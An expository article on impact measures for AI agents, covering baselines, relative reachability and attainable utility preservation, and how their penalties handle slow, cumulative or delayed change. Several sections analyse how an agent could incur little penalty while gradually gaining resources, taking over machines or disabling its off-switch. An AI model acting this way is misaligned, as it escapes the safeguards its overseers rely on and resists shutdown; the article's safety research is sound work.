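# Impact measures for AI agents that detect gradual, cumulative change

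## What an impact measure is and what gradual change means

An impact measure quantifies how much an agent has changed its environment. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's task reward, so the agent scores higher when it does the same job with less disruption. Most work on impact measures, along with the vocabulary, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward.

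A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's reward function assigns to what just happened. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count: a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. This matters for slow change because losses far in the future can lose most of their weight. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a default of 0.996, so a loss a hundred steps away keeps about two thirds of its weight and a loss a thousand steps away keeps less than 2%.

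A reward function covers only what its designer thought to include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. Changes that the agent causes but its task did not call for are called side effects. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact, and noted that the hard part is defining change formally.

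### The penalty and its weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the idea in the form that most later work uses. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state that $s_{t+1}$ is compared with. The *deviation measure* $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that number reduces the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the same formula with $\lambda$ for the weight, and says that it covers most proposals in the literature.

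Krakovna and colleagues explain the weight with two tasks. In one, the agent has to get from point A to point B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that walking around the vase loses the agent 1 point of reward, that making the omelette gains it 50, and that each breakage has a deviation of 0.5 and is penalized once, by $0.5\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 2, the agent breaks the vase, because the penalty is smaller than the reward lost by walking around it. If $\beta$ is above 100, the agent doesn't make the omelette, because the penalty for breaking the eggs is larger than the reward. If $\beta$ is between 2 and 100, the agent avoids the vase and makes the omelette.

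The formula weighs reward against a penalty for damage, without distinguishing intended damage, like the broken eggs, from accidental damage, like the broken vase. It works in these two cases because the omelette's reward outweighs the damage it requires, while the short cut saves very little. If reaching point B earned a reward of 50 and the vase blocked the only way there, the same agent would break the vase. A hard constraint that the starting state must always remain reachable would prevent this, but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward.

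Armstrong and Levinstein (2017; dated 2015 on the title page), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were already concerned that an agent might accept a large impact in exchange for a large gain. Their formula is $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is the utility of the task, $R$ the penalty and $\mu$ the weight. They bound $u$ from above but not $R$, so beyond some level of disruption, no success at the task can outweigh the penalty.

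### Three baselines

In the formulas below, the bracketed number above a state shows how many steps the agent followed its own policy before switching to the *noop*, the action that stands for doing nothing for one time step.

- The *starting state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began: $s'_t=s_0$.
- The *initial inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since it began: $s'_t=s_t^{(0)}$.
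- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only: $s'_t=s_t^{(t-1)}$.

Amodei and colleagues considered measuring distance from the starting state, called this "very naive", and then considered a comparison with a very passive policy. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of interrupting it. Later authors mostly replaced "never switched on" with a policy of endless noops, which is easier to simulate, though "doing nothing" is hard to define in many real tasks. Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise version of this comparison in 2019, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a revision of their paper that year.

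Each baseline creates its own unwanted incentives and rests on a different guess about how the world came to suit the people in it. As Turner and colleagues explain, the starting state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent began, the initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would put it in order, and the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

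*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline used throughout the side-effects literature as a point from which to measure impact, not a standard of good performance. A baseline in which a vase falls off a conveyor belt and breaks is therefore legitimate.

Nobody observes the two inaction baselines, so the agent has to predict them. For this reason, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a prediction model as a third requirement, alongside the baseline and the measure of difference. The paper's "future inaction" baseline is a close relative of the stepwise baseline. After a thousand steps, the stepwise comparison needs a forecast of one step, while the initial inaction comparison needs a forecast of a thousand.

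### Three deviation measures

Two of the common deviation measures rest on *reachability*, the ease with which an agent can get from one state to another:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor used to compute reachability. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, shrinks as the route gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. If $\gamma_r=1$, reachability depends only on whether a route exists.

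*Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline from where things now stand:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t)$$

This measure handles cumulative change poorly. The first irreversible act raises it to its maximum of 1, and it stays there whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues devised *relative reachability* to repair this. It takes each of the $n$ possible states $s$, asks how much harder $s$ has become to reach than it is from the baseline, and averages the losses, where $[x]_+$ stands for $x$ if $x$ is positive and for 0 otherwise:

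$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\big[R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\big]_+$$

The paper's worked example has two vases and therefore four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both intact, from which all four states are reachable, and $\gamma_r=1$. Once the agent has broken the first vase, it can never again reach two of the states (both intact, and only the second broken), so the deviation is 2/4. If the second vase would have broken in the baseline anyway, the only state lost is the one in which the second vase alone is broken, and the deviation falls to 1/4.

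Breaking both vases gives a deviation of 3/4, so the second adds only 1/4 to the first vase's 1/2. In a room with more vases, breaking $k$ of them gives a deviation of $1-2^{-k}$, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. Relative reachability does respond to the size of the damage, but in this example it responds less as damage accumulates, because each further loss comes out of a smaller remaining stock of options. This flattening depends on weighting every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest unequal weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, as future work.

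*Attainable utility* is the most reward an agent could obtain from a state under a given reward function. Alexander Turner, posting on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, proposed it as the basis of an impact measure in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). His argument was that impact is at bottom a change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip leaves that ability almost untouched, and turning the planet into paperclips does not. The measure takes $m$ auxiliary reward functions, unrelated to the task, and averages the change in what the agent could get under each:

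$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|V_i(s'_t)-V_i(s_t)\big|$$

$V_i(s)$ is the attainable utility of state $s$ under the $i$-th auxiliary function. Turner and colleagues drew these functions at random, and in their small grid worlds five were enough to keep an agent from causing side effects that none of them described.

The bars in the formula mean absolute value, so gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses. If an agent quietly gathered resources or access that let it do more of everything, the change would register under attainable utility but score zero under relative reachability. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that avoids shutdown, which can do more than one that accepts it. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize that gain. Krakovna and colleagues also see a drawback to penalizing gains, since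 this can discourage an agent from making changes people would like.

The effect of a penalty's weight, $\lambda$, depends on the units of the deviation measure. Turner and colleagues scale their penalty by dividing it by the total attainable utility under the noop. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can obtain nothing under any auxiliary function. The scaled penalty for that step is therefore exactly 1, and the agent nets $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. They advise starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

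### Three kinds of slow change

None of these definitions includes speed. Most of the examples that shaped the field, like the breaking vase, involve a change that happens in one step. There are at least three kinds of slow change, and they need different treatment.

*Accumulation* is the sum of many effects of the agent, each negligible on its own. A *delayed effect* comes from one action whose consequences appear or grow later. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks some steps later when the belt carries it over the edge. *Drift* is change that would have happened without the agent, such as the hands of a clock moving or a plate of sushi travelling along a belt towards a customer.

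A good impact measure should count accumulation and delayed effects but not drift. The agent is responsible only for changes it caused, and penalizing it for drift would give it a reason to stop the drift.

Almost everything has delayed effects, so an impact measure has to limit which ones it counts. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that merely turning an AI on rearranges particles compared with leaving it off, and that the differences compound over time. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and so decides a very close election. They don't call the breakfast high-impact, despite its large consequence, because many other trivial events could have swung the vote. A measure should count only growth that someone could have predicted beforehand. This is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on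 the predictor's skill. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent with a very good model of a chaotic world will predict large consequences from its ordinary movements, and may do nothing at all.

Drift and accumulation can also affect the same quantity, and the baseline then has to separate their effects. For example, a hypothetical reservoir starts with 100 units of water. At each step, 1 unit evaporates and the agent pumps out 2, so 70 units remain after ten steps. The deviation measure in this example is the difference in water level.

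| Baseline | Level in the baseline at step 10 | Deviation from the actual 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 30 |
| Initial inaction | 90 | 20 |
| Stepwise inaction | 72 | 2 |

The starting state baseline attributes the 10 units of evaporation to the agent. The initial inaction baseline measures exactly the agent's share of the loss. The stepwise baseline gives a deviation of 2, because the water the agent pumped out earlier is missing from both states being compared. The deviation is also 2 at the first step and at the thirtieth, when only a tenth of the water is left.

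Suppose instead that the agent never pumps, but makes a hairline crack in the dam at the first step, and the crack starts to leak at the fifth. If we measure deviation by water level, the stepwise deviation is zero at the first step because no water has escaped yet. It is also zero at every later step because the baseline then includes the crack.

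## What a stepwise penalty adds up to over many small steps

In the reservoir example, the stepwise penalty registers the slow loss of water because it applies at every step. The deviation was only 2 after ten steps, although 30 units of water had gone, but each step adds a penalty of 2, so the total after ten steps is 20. This equals the agent's own share of the loss and the penalty under the initial inaction baseline.

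Some stepwise penalties miss gradual change, usually because of the rule that converts each step's difference into a penalty. Restarting the comparison at each step doesn't by itself cause the problem. The numbers in this argument are illustrative, not findings from the literature.

### Adding up absolute changes

Lindner and colleagues write the two inaction baselines as the same forecast of doing nothing, but with different starting points. If the noop changes nothing, as in a room where objects stay wherever the agent leaves them, the initial inaction baseline stays at $s_0$ and the stepwise baseline is the previous state.

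Let $V(s)$ be whatever the designer measures, for example a water level, or the attainable utility under one auxiliary reward function. The stepwise charge at step $t$ is the absolute change in $V$ since the step before. Over $T$ steps, without discounting, the charges satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big|\;\ge\;\big|V(s_T)-V(s_0)\big|$$

This is the triangle inequality, which means that a path is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. The left side is the agent's total penalty, and the right side is the net change since the agent started. The agent therefore can't reduce its total penalty by splitting one large change into a thousand small ones. If every step moves $V$ in the same direction, the two sides are equal.

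Turner and colleagues similarly describe their penalty as penalizing the distance travelled in a space with one dimension for each auxiliary reward function. Turner had already used the triangle inequality in 2018 to argue that dividing an agent's actions more finely can raise the total penalty but never lower it.

The total penalty is never less than the lasting change, but it can be much more, because it measures the length of the whole path rather than the distance between its ends. If the agent lowers the water by 10 units and then refills it, the total is 20 even though the net change is zero.

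The bound also holds for relative reachability, because the net loss over a path can't exceed the sum of the losses along the way. In the two-vase example, the stepwise penalties add up to 3/4, the same as the deviation from the state with both vases intact. The total therefore flattens with more vases in the same way under either baseline.

The stepwise baseline makes a bigger difference with unreachability. Measured against the starting state, the deviation is 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Measured against the previous state, each new breakage adds a penalty of 1 because it makes that state unreachable. An agent that breaks a hundred vases one at a time therefore receives a total penalty of 100, while an agent that breaks all hundred with a single action receives a penalty of 1.

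The inequality depends on two conditions: no discounting, and a noop that changes nothing.

In practice, agents usually discount future penalties. With a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that does 1 unit of damage a step for a thousand steps incurs a total penalty of about 245, while one that does all the damage at the first step incurs 1,000. But the same discount applies to the task reward, so if each unit of damage earns its reward at the same step, postponing both does not improve the trade-off between them. Discounting favours the agent only when the reward comes before the damage.

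The second condition matters more. In the reservoir example, evaporation did not distort the sum, because the same amount of water evaporates whatever the agent does. But the effect of the crack in the dam grows after the action, during steps in which the agent does nothing that a stepwise comparison could penalize.

Even where the inequality holds, the agent can keep adding to its impact as long as the reward for each step exceeds the penalty. If each unit of water brings the agent 3 points of reward and a 2-point penalty, the agent gains 1 point on every unit, so it pumps the reservoir dry. The penalty is the same for the last unit as for the first, though the people who drink the water would probably value the last unit far more. A designer could choose a $V$ that falls more steeply as the reservoir empties, or cap the total impact with an impact budget.

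### Squares and tolerances

Krakovna and colleagues give a general form that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(s'_t)-V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the things the designer measures (states to reach, or reward functions to satisfy), $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a penalty. They test two choices of $f$, the absolute value and a version that counts only losses. Both satisfy $f(a+b)\le f(a)+f(b)$, which the argument above depends on, so the penalty for a combined change is never more than the total penalty for its parts.

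A squared penalty depends on how a change is divided into steps. One step of size 100 adds a penalty of 10,000, a hundred steps of size 1 add 100 in total, and ten thousand steps of size 0.01 add 1. In general, a total change of $D$ in $n$ equal steps adds $D^2/n$, so the agent can make the penalty arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps.

A designer might still have a reason to square the differences, since squaring makes the agent avoid large shocks without being overly cautious about small changes. But the agent will then also tolerate a long series of small changes. Taking the square root has the opposite effect. The hundred small steps still add up to a penalty of 100, while the single large one gets a penalty of 10, so the agent prefers to do its damage all at once. For changes in one direction, only a penalty proportional to the size of the change gives the same total however the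 agent divides the change up.

Squaring causes trouble when it is combined with a stepwise baseline. If the designer instead squares the difference between the starting and final states and applies the penalty once, it is 10,000 whether the agent makes the change in one step or many.

A tolerance widens the gap between the penalties for many small steps and for one large step. If the penalty ignores the first unit of change at each step and penalizes only the excess, the hundred small steps incur no penalty, while the single large step incurs a penalty of 99. A rule that forbids any action with a deviation above 1, and otherwise imposes no penalty, also allows all hundred small steps, because it limits the deviation of each action but not their sum.

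A penalty can also have a tolerance that nobody chose, for example because of rounding. If the software stores $V$ to the nearest whole number and compares two predictions at each step, it can miss a difference of 0.3 every time.

Random error has a similar effect. Suppose the estimate of each step's change has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. A harmless action then receives an average penalty of about 8 from the noise alone, and an action that changes $V$ by 1 receives only about 0.04 more. Over a hundred such steps, the damage adds about 4 to the total penalty on average, instead of the 100 it would add without noise. This is because, after averaging over the noise, the penalty for a small change grows roughly with the square of the change rather than its absolute value.

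An error in the estimate of $V$ is less harmful if it is fixed. When the agent uses the same imperfect estimate throughout, the triangle inequality still applies to that estimate, so the total penalty can fall short of the true net change by at most the sum of the estimate's errors at the start and end of the path.

### Dividing by what the agent can already attain

Turner and colleagues call their method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could obtain under auxiliary reward function $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and acted optimally for that function afterwards, and let $\varnothing$ be the noop. The penalty and its scaling term are

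$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The formula divides by Scale because the units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best under it, but makes every difference in $Q_i$ ten times larger. Dividing by Scale cancels the factor of ten.

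This scaling does not cancel a constant added to an auxiliary reward. With a discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises all of its attainable utilities by 250. The differences between those utilities stay the same but the denominator grows, so the scaled penalty shrinks. Turner and colleagues also offer an alternative denominator, the penalty of some mild reference action, and show that the scaled penalty then stays the same whether the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added.

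Because the agent recomputes Scale in every state, gradual change can incur a smaller total penalty than a single jump of the same size. Suppose there is one auxiliary function, and the agent's attainable utility grows from 1 to 100 at 1% a step while the noop would leave it unchanged. The growth takes about 463 steps, each with a scaled penalty of 0.01, for a total of about 4.6 before multiplication by $\lambda$. A single jump from 1 to 100 incurs a penalty of 99. Without the division by Scale, the total would be 99 for both routes.

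Losses behave differently, because a single loss can never exceed what the agent had to begin with.

| Change in attainable utility | Cost in 1% steps | Cost in a single step |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 100 | 4.6 | 99 |
| From 100 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The division therefore penalizes an agent less for gaining options gradually than for gaining them suddenly, and more for losing them gradually. The worry is an agent that slowly acquires resources or access, and the penalty uses absolute values partly to catch such gains.

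This matters more when attainable utility has more room to grow. The auxiliary rewards in the grid-world experiments lay between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.996 no attainable utility could exceed 250. It could therefore rise a hundredfold only if it started at 2.5 or less. Fixing the denominator at its starting value would restore the triangle inequality, but the penalty's unit would no longer adapt to the agent's situation.

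Turner himself proposed a different denominator in 2020. He objected that the original one weakens the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. He also thought that equal gains matter more when the agent can already get most of the possible reward. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of that reward by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. He wanted a penalty that would still be effective when the absolute changes were small.

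His revised version drops the auxiliary functions and uses the agent's own reward function $R$, counting only gains. With $s'$ as the state that follows the action and $s''$ as the state that follows the noop, it is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. If it is zero, Turner has the agent do nothing.

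Suppose the agent takes the best available action, and neither that action nor the noop brings an immediate reward. The numerator and the denominator then differ only by the discount factor, so the penalty for the step is $\lambda/\gamma$, or roughly $\lambda$, however little the agent gains by it. The total penalty is about $463\lambda$ for a climb of 463 such steps and about $\lambda$ for a single jump. Small steps no longer keep the total penalty low, but the total now depends more on the number of steps than on the total gain. If the designer makes each time step half as long, the penalty for the same climb roughly doubles.

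Later work suggests that AUP may not need the division. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, applied AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and Turner later remarked that the normalization had turned out to be unnecessary. Without the division, the triangle inequality applies again.

### What attainable utility counts in advance

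Attainable utility measures what the agent could get, including what it does not yet have. As a result, some long sequences of actions incur a very small total penalty, even when the penalty adds up correctly across steps.

Consider an auxiliary function whose goal is $n$ steps away, and let its value from there be $g^n$, where $g$ is the discount factor. When the agent is $k$ steps away, a step towards the goal has a $Q$ of $g^k$. Waiting for one step has a $Q$ of $g^{k+1}$, because the agent can still set off a step later. The unscaled charge for the step is the difference, $g^k(1-g)$. Adding the charges for the whole walk gives

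$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}g^k(1-g)=g\,(1-g^n)$$

For a goal 100 steps away, the total is 0.63 if $g=0.99$, 0.33 if $g=0.996$, and 0.095 if $g=0.999$. The total approaches zero as $g$ approaches 1.

The total is low because the agent could already reach the goal when it started, and the measure included most of the goal's value from that point. The size of the steps doesn't matter, since the total penalty would also be $g(1-g^n)$ if the agent could jump to the goal in one action.

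Suppose the goal is to control a hundred machines, and the agent can take over one per step. With $g=0.999$, the penalties for taking over all hundred add up to 0.095. If the agent first needed a password to reach the machines, obtaining it would raise the attainable utility from zero to about 0.9, so most of the penalty would fall on that step and little on the takeover itself.

Lowering the discount factor is an imperfect fix. Turner and colleagues found that low values substantially penalize ordinary movement, because attainable utility then depends heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. In a level where the agent can get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, the best value was about 0.996. Performance fell as the discount factor approached 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

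*Attainable Utility Preservation*, an essay on these experiments, attributes one failure to the same property. An agent that would otherwise be shut down disables its off-switch and incurs little penalty. The penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible, which very often means disabling the switch anyway. The penalty is small because these two futures are almost the same. Forecasting a longer period of inaction can make the difference between them larger.

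### Charging once or at every step

A stepwise penalty counts a change once, when it happens. A penalty that compares the current state with a fixed baseline at every step counts the same change repeatedly for as long as it lasts, so the totals can differ enormously.

In a version of the reservoir example without evaporation, the agent drains 1 unit a step for ten steps. The stepwise total is 10. The deviation from the starting level is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and so on, for a total of 55. If the agent then leaves the water low for 90 more steps, the stepwise total is still 10, but the total deviation from the starting level is 955.

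All four cases below last 100 steps and end with the reservoir 10 units lower.

| How the agent drains the reservoir | Stepwise total | Total against the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units at the first step | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 unit a step over the first 10 steps | 10 | 955 |
| 0.1 units a step over all 100 steps | 10 | 505 |
| 1 unit a step over the last 10 steps | 10 | 55 |

The stepwise total does not depend on timing, while the total against the starting level grows the longer the water is missing. The second total therefore penalizes slow or late damage less than sudden, early damage. This is defensible, since a town without water for 90 steps is worse off than a town without it for one. But it means a fixed baseline can penalize gradual change less than sudden change, even though it seems the natural remedy for gradual change.

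If the designer compared the reservoir with its starting level only once, at the end, the penalty would be 10 in every case, so the choice of baseline doesn't produce these differences by itself.

The two schemes can even be equivalent when the task never ends and future penalties are discounted. Penalizing a permanent loss of $D$ at every step from the moment it occurs gives a discounted total of $D/(1-\gamma)$, which is $250D$ when $\gamma=0.996$. As long as the losses are permanent and all in one direction, penalizing them at every step with a weight of $\beta$ gives the agent the same incentives as penalizing them once with a weight of $250\beta$. The incentives differ when the task ends or when the agent can reverse the loss.

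This makes it hard to compare penalties at the same weight. In the reservoir, the total penalty under the fixed baseline is 5.5 times the stepwise total if the task ends after ten steps, and 95.5 times if it ends after a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning $\beta$ separately for each penalty in each environment, over eight values from 0.1 to 300.

They prefer to penalize each transition once, when the agent receives its reward for it. Turner and colleagues give a similar reason for using the stepwise baseline. If a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken, the initial inaction baseline keeps penalizing the robot for as long as the vase stays whole, so the robot has a reason to break the vase after collecting the reward.

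The same continuing penalty would give the agent in the reservoir example a reason to put the water back. The stepwise penalty gives it no such reason because, as *Attainable Utility Preservation* puts it, each action sets a new status quo. Refilling the reservoir adds another 10 to the total penalty if the measure counts gains as well as losses, and nothing if it counts only losses. Either way, the 10 already incurred remains.

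## Effects that grow after the action, and how predicted futures capture them

The stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's last action with a noop, so comparing the actual state with the baseline state shows only what that action changed within one step. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step after the agent lets go, the vase is falling but still whole. When it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing on that step, so the actual state and the baseline are the same. The penalty therefore never includes the breakage.

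How much the plain comparison misses depends on what the designer measures. If the designer measures whether the vase is whole, or how much water a reservoir holds, the comparison misses the delayed effect completely. Attainable utility and reachability do better because they depend on what the agent could still do. If nothing can catch the falling vase, the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go, because it has already lost most of the attainable utility of any goal that needs the vase.

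A vase on a slow conveyor belt is harder to handle. Putting the vase on the belt hardly changes what the agent can attain, because the agent could still take it off. The agent later loses its last chance to save the vase while doing nothing, and doing nothing (a noop) never incurs a stepwise penalty.

The off-switch failure has the same cause, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a numerical example. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the attainable utility is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250.

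### Comparing two predicted futures

Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by comparing what would happen next from each state. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent acts, which leads to the state $s_t$. A model predicts $s'_t$, the state that a noop would have led to.
2. Starting from each of these states, the model predicts what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. These two predictions are the inaction rollouts.
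3. For each thing $x$ that the designer measures, the agent calculates $V_x$ at every step of both rollouts and takes a weighted average, in which each step has $\gamma$ times the weight of the step before.
4. The deviation measure then uses the difference between these averages instead of the difference between the present values.

Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ after one noop, and $I^k(s)$ the state after $k$ noops. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, the weighted average is

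$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

and the penalty is

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(RV_x(s'_t)-RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues call $RV_x$ the *rollout value*. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The sum also has a recursive form, which lets the agent calculate the rollout value of a state from that of the next state, without simulating the whole future again:

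$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\,V_x(s)+\gamma\,RV_x\big(I(s)\big)$$

The paper prints this formula with $1-\gamma$ multiplying both terms, which does not match the paper's sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, the printed version would give the next step about 1% of the present step's weight instead of 99%, and later steps almost none.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later, and $V$ is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. With $\gamma=0.99$, the rollout value is 1 from the baseline and about 0.02 from the actual state, so the penalty is 0.98. If the agent then does nothing, the actual state and the baseline are the same at every later step, so there is no further penalty.

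Rollouts also extend the triangle inequality to worlds that change during a noop, such as those with leaking dams or conveyor belts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the rollout value approaches the long-run average of $V$ if the agent does nothing more. Waiting one step with a noop doesn't change that average, so the inequality applies again. In a deterministic world, the agent's total penalty is therefore at least the long-run difference between stopping now and never having started.

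One weakness is that the formula averages over time before applying $f$, so an early gain can cancel a later loss. If an action makes the water level 1 unit higher than it would otherwise be for 69 steps, then 1 unit lower permanently, the rollout values with $\gamma=0.99$ are almost equal and the penalty is close to zero. Applying $f$ to the difference at each step and then averaging would prevent this.

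### Comparing at a single later time

Turner and colleagues use a simpler method that compares the two rollouts at one chosen time. In their experiments, the planning agents predicted the result of an action followed by noops up to time step 9, in episodes of at most 20 steps. With this comparison, their agent no longer disabled the off-switch. The version that looked only one step ahead did disable it, unless the penalty's weight was above 1. The exact length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they included the relevant events.

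As Krakovna and colleagues point out, this method is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after the chosen time. A comparison at step 9 fully counts a vase that breaks at step 8 but omits one that breaks at step 10. It also omits any change that has reversed itself by step 9. The discounted average includes all of these effects, with different weights.

However, a single comparison doesn't discount the effects it does include. If a designer knows that a process takes about 900 steps, comparing the rollouts at step 1,000 counts its whole effect, while the discounted average with $\gamma=0.99$ gives a weight of about 0.0001 to a change that appears after 900 steps.

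### Why slow effects count for little

If a permanent change appears $k$ steps after the action, its total weight is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\gamma^j=\gamma^k$$

| Delay before the change | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.996$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

How long these delays last in real time depends on the length of a time step. A thousand steps last about 17 minutes if each step is a second, and almost three years if each is a day. A discount factor that works well for a robot arm could therefore make an agent that acts once a day give almost no weight to damage that appears three years later.

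The same formula applies to the crack in the dam. Suppose that the reservoir holds 100 units of water, that nothing evaporates, and that the agent's crack starts to leak at the fifth step and eventually empties the reservoir. Each unit of water counts according to when it leaves. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalties for making the crack are:

| Speed of the leak | Steps to empty the reservoir | Penalty |
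|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a step | 100 | 61 |
| 0.1 units a step | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 units a step | 10,000 | 0.96 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise comparison of water levels gives a penalty of zero in all three cases, so rollouts are an improvement. But the reservoir ends up empty every time, and the slowest leak is penalized less than a sixtieth as much as the fastest. If the agent gets 5 points of reward for making the crack and the penalty has a weight of 1, it avoids the two faster leaks and causes the slowest.

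Rollouts don't add this bias to an agent that already discounts the future. If the agent incurred the penalty only when the damage appeared $k$ steps later, it would still multiply that penalty by $\gamma^k$ when choosing its action. The designer could give the rollouts a higher discount factor than the task, but the agent would then need longer predictions. The first 460 or so steps carry 99% of the weight when $\gamma=0.99$, compared with about the first 4,600 when $\gamma=0.999$.

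### Errors in long predictions

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and is useless after its first mistake. The chance that it is still right after 100 steps is 37%, and after 1,000 steps it is 0.004%. These equal the discount weights at those steps for $\gamma=0.99$, so discounting can be a reasonable way to give less weight to unreliable predictions. But raising the discount factor to catch slow effects also gives more weight to the predictions most likely to be wrong.

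Both rollouts come from the same model, so some of its errors cancel, such as overestimating evaporation by the same amount in both. But errors about the effect of the action itself can distort the penalty. If the model omits leakage through cracks, for example, it predicts a full reservoir in both rollouts and the penalty is zero.

Prediction errors are especially serious when an effect compounds. If an effect grows by 2% a step and the model predicts 1%, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 140 after 500. With $\gamma=0.99$, growth of 2% a step also exceeds the discounting, so later steps add more to the penalty than earlier ones until the growth stops. The penalty then depends mostly on the later steps, which the model is least likely to predict correctly.

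The early experiments did not test how much such errors affect rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict the outcomes of noops, as Turner and colleagues did for their planning agents. Krakovna and colleagues also left out the stepwise results for the off-switch environment, because their recursive method assumes a deterministic world and that environment isn't deterministic.

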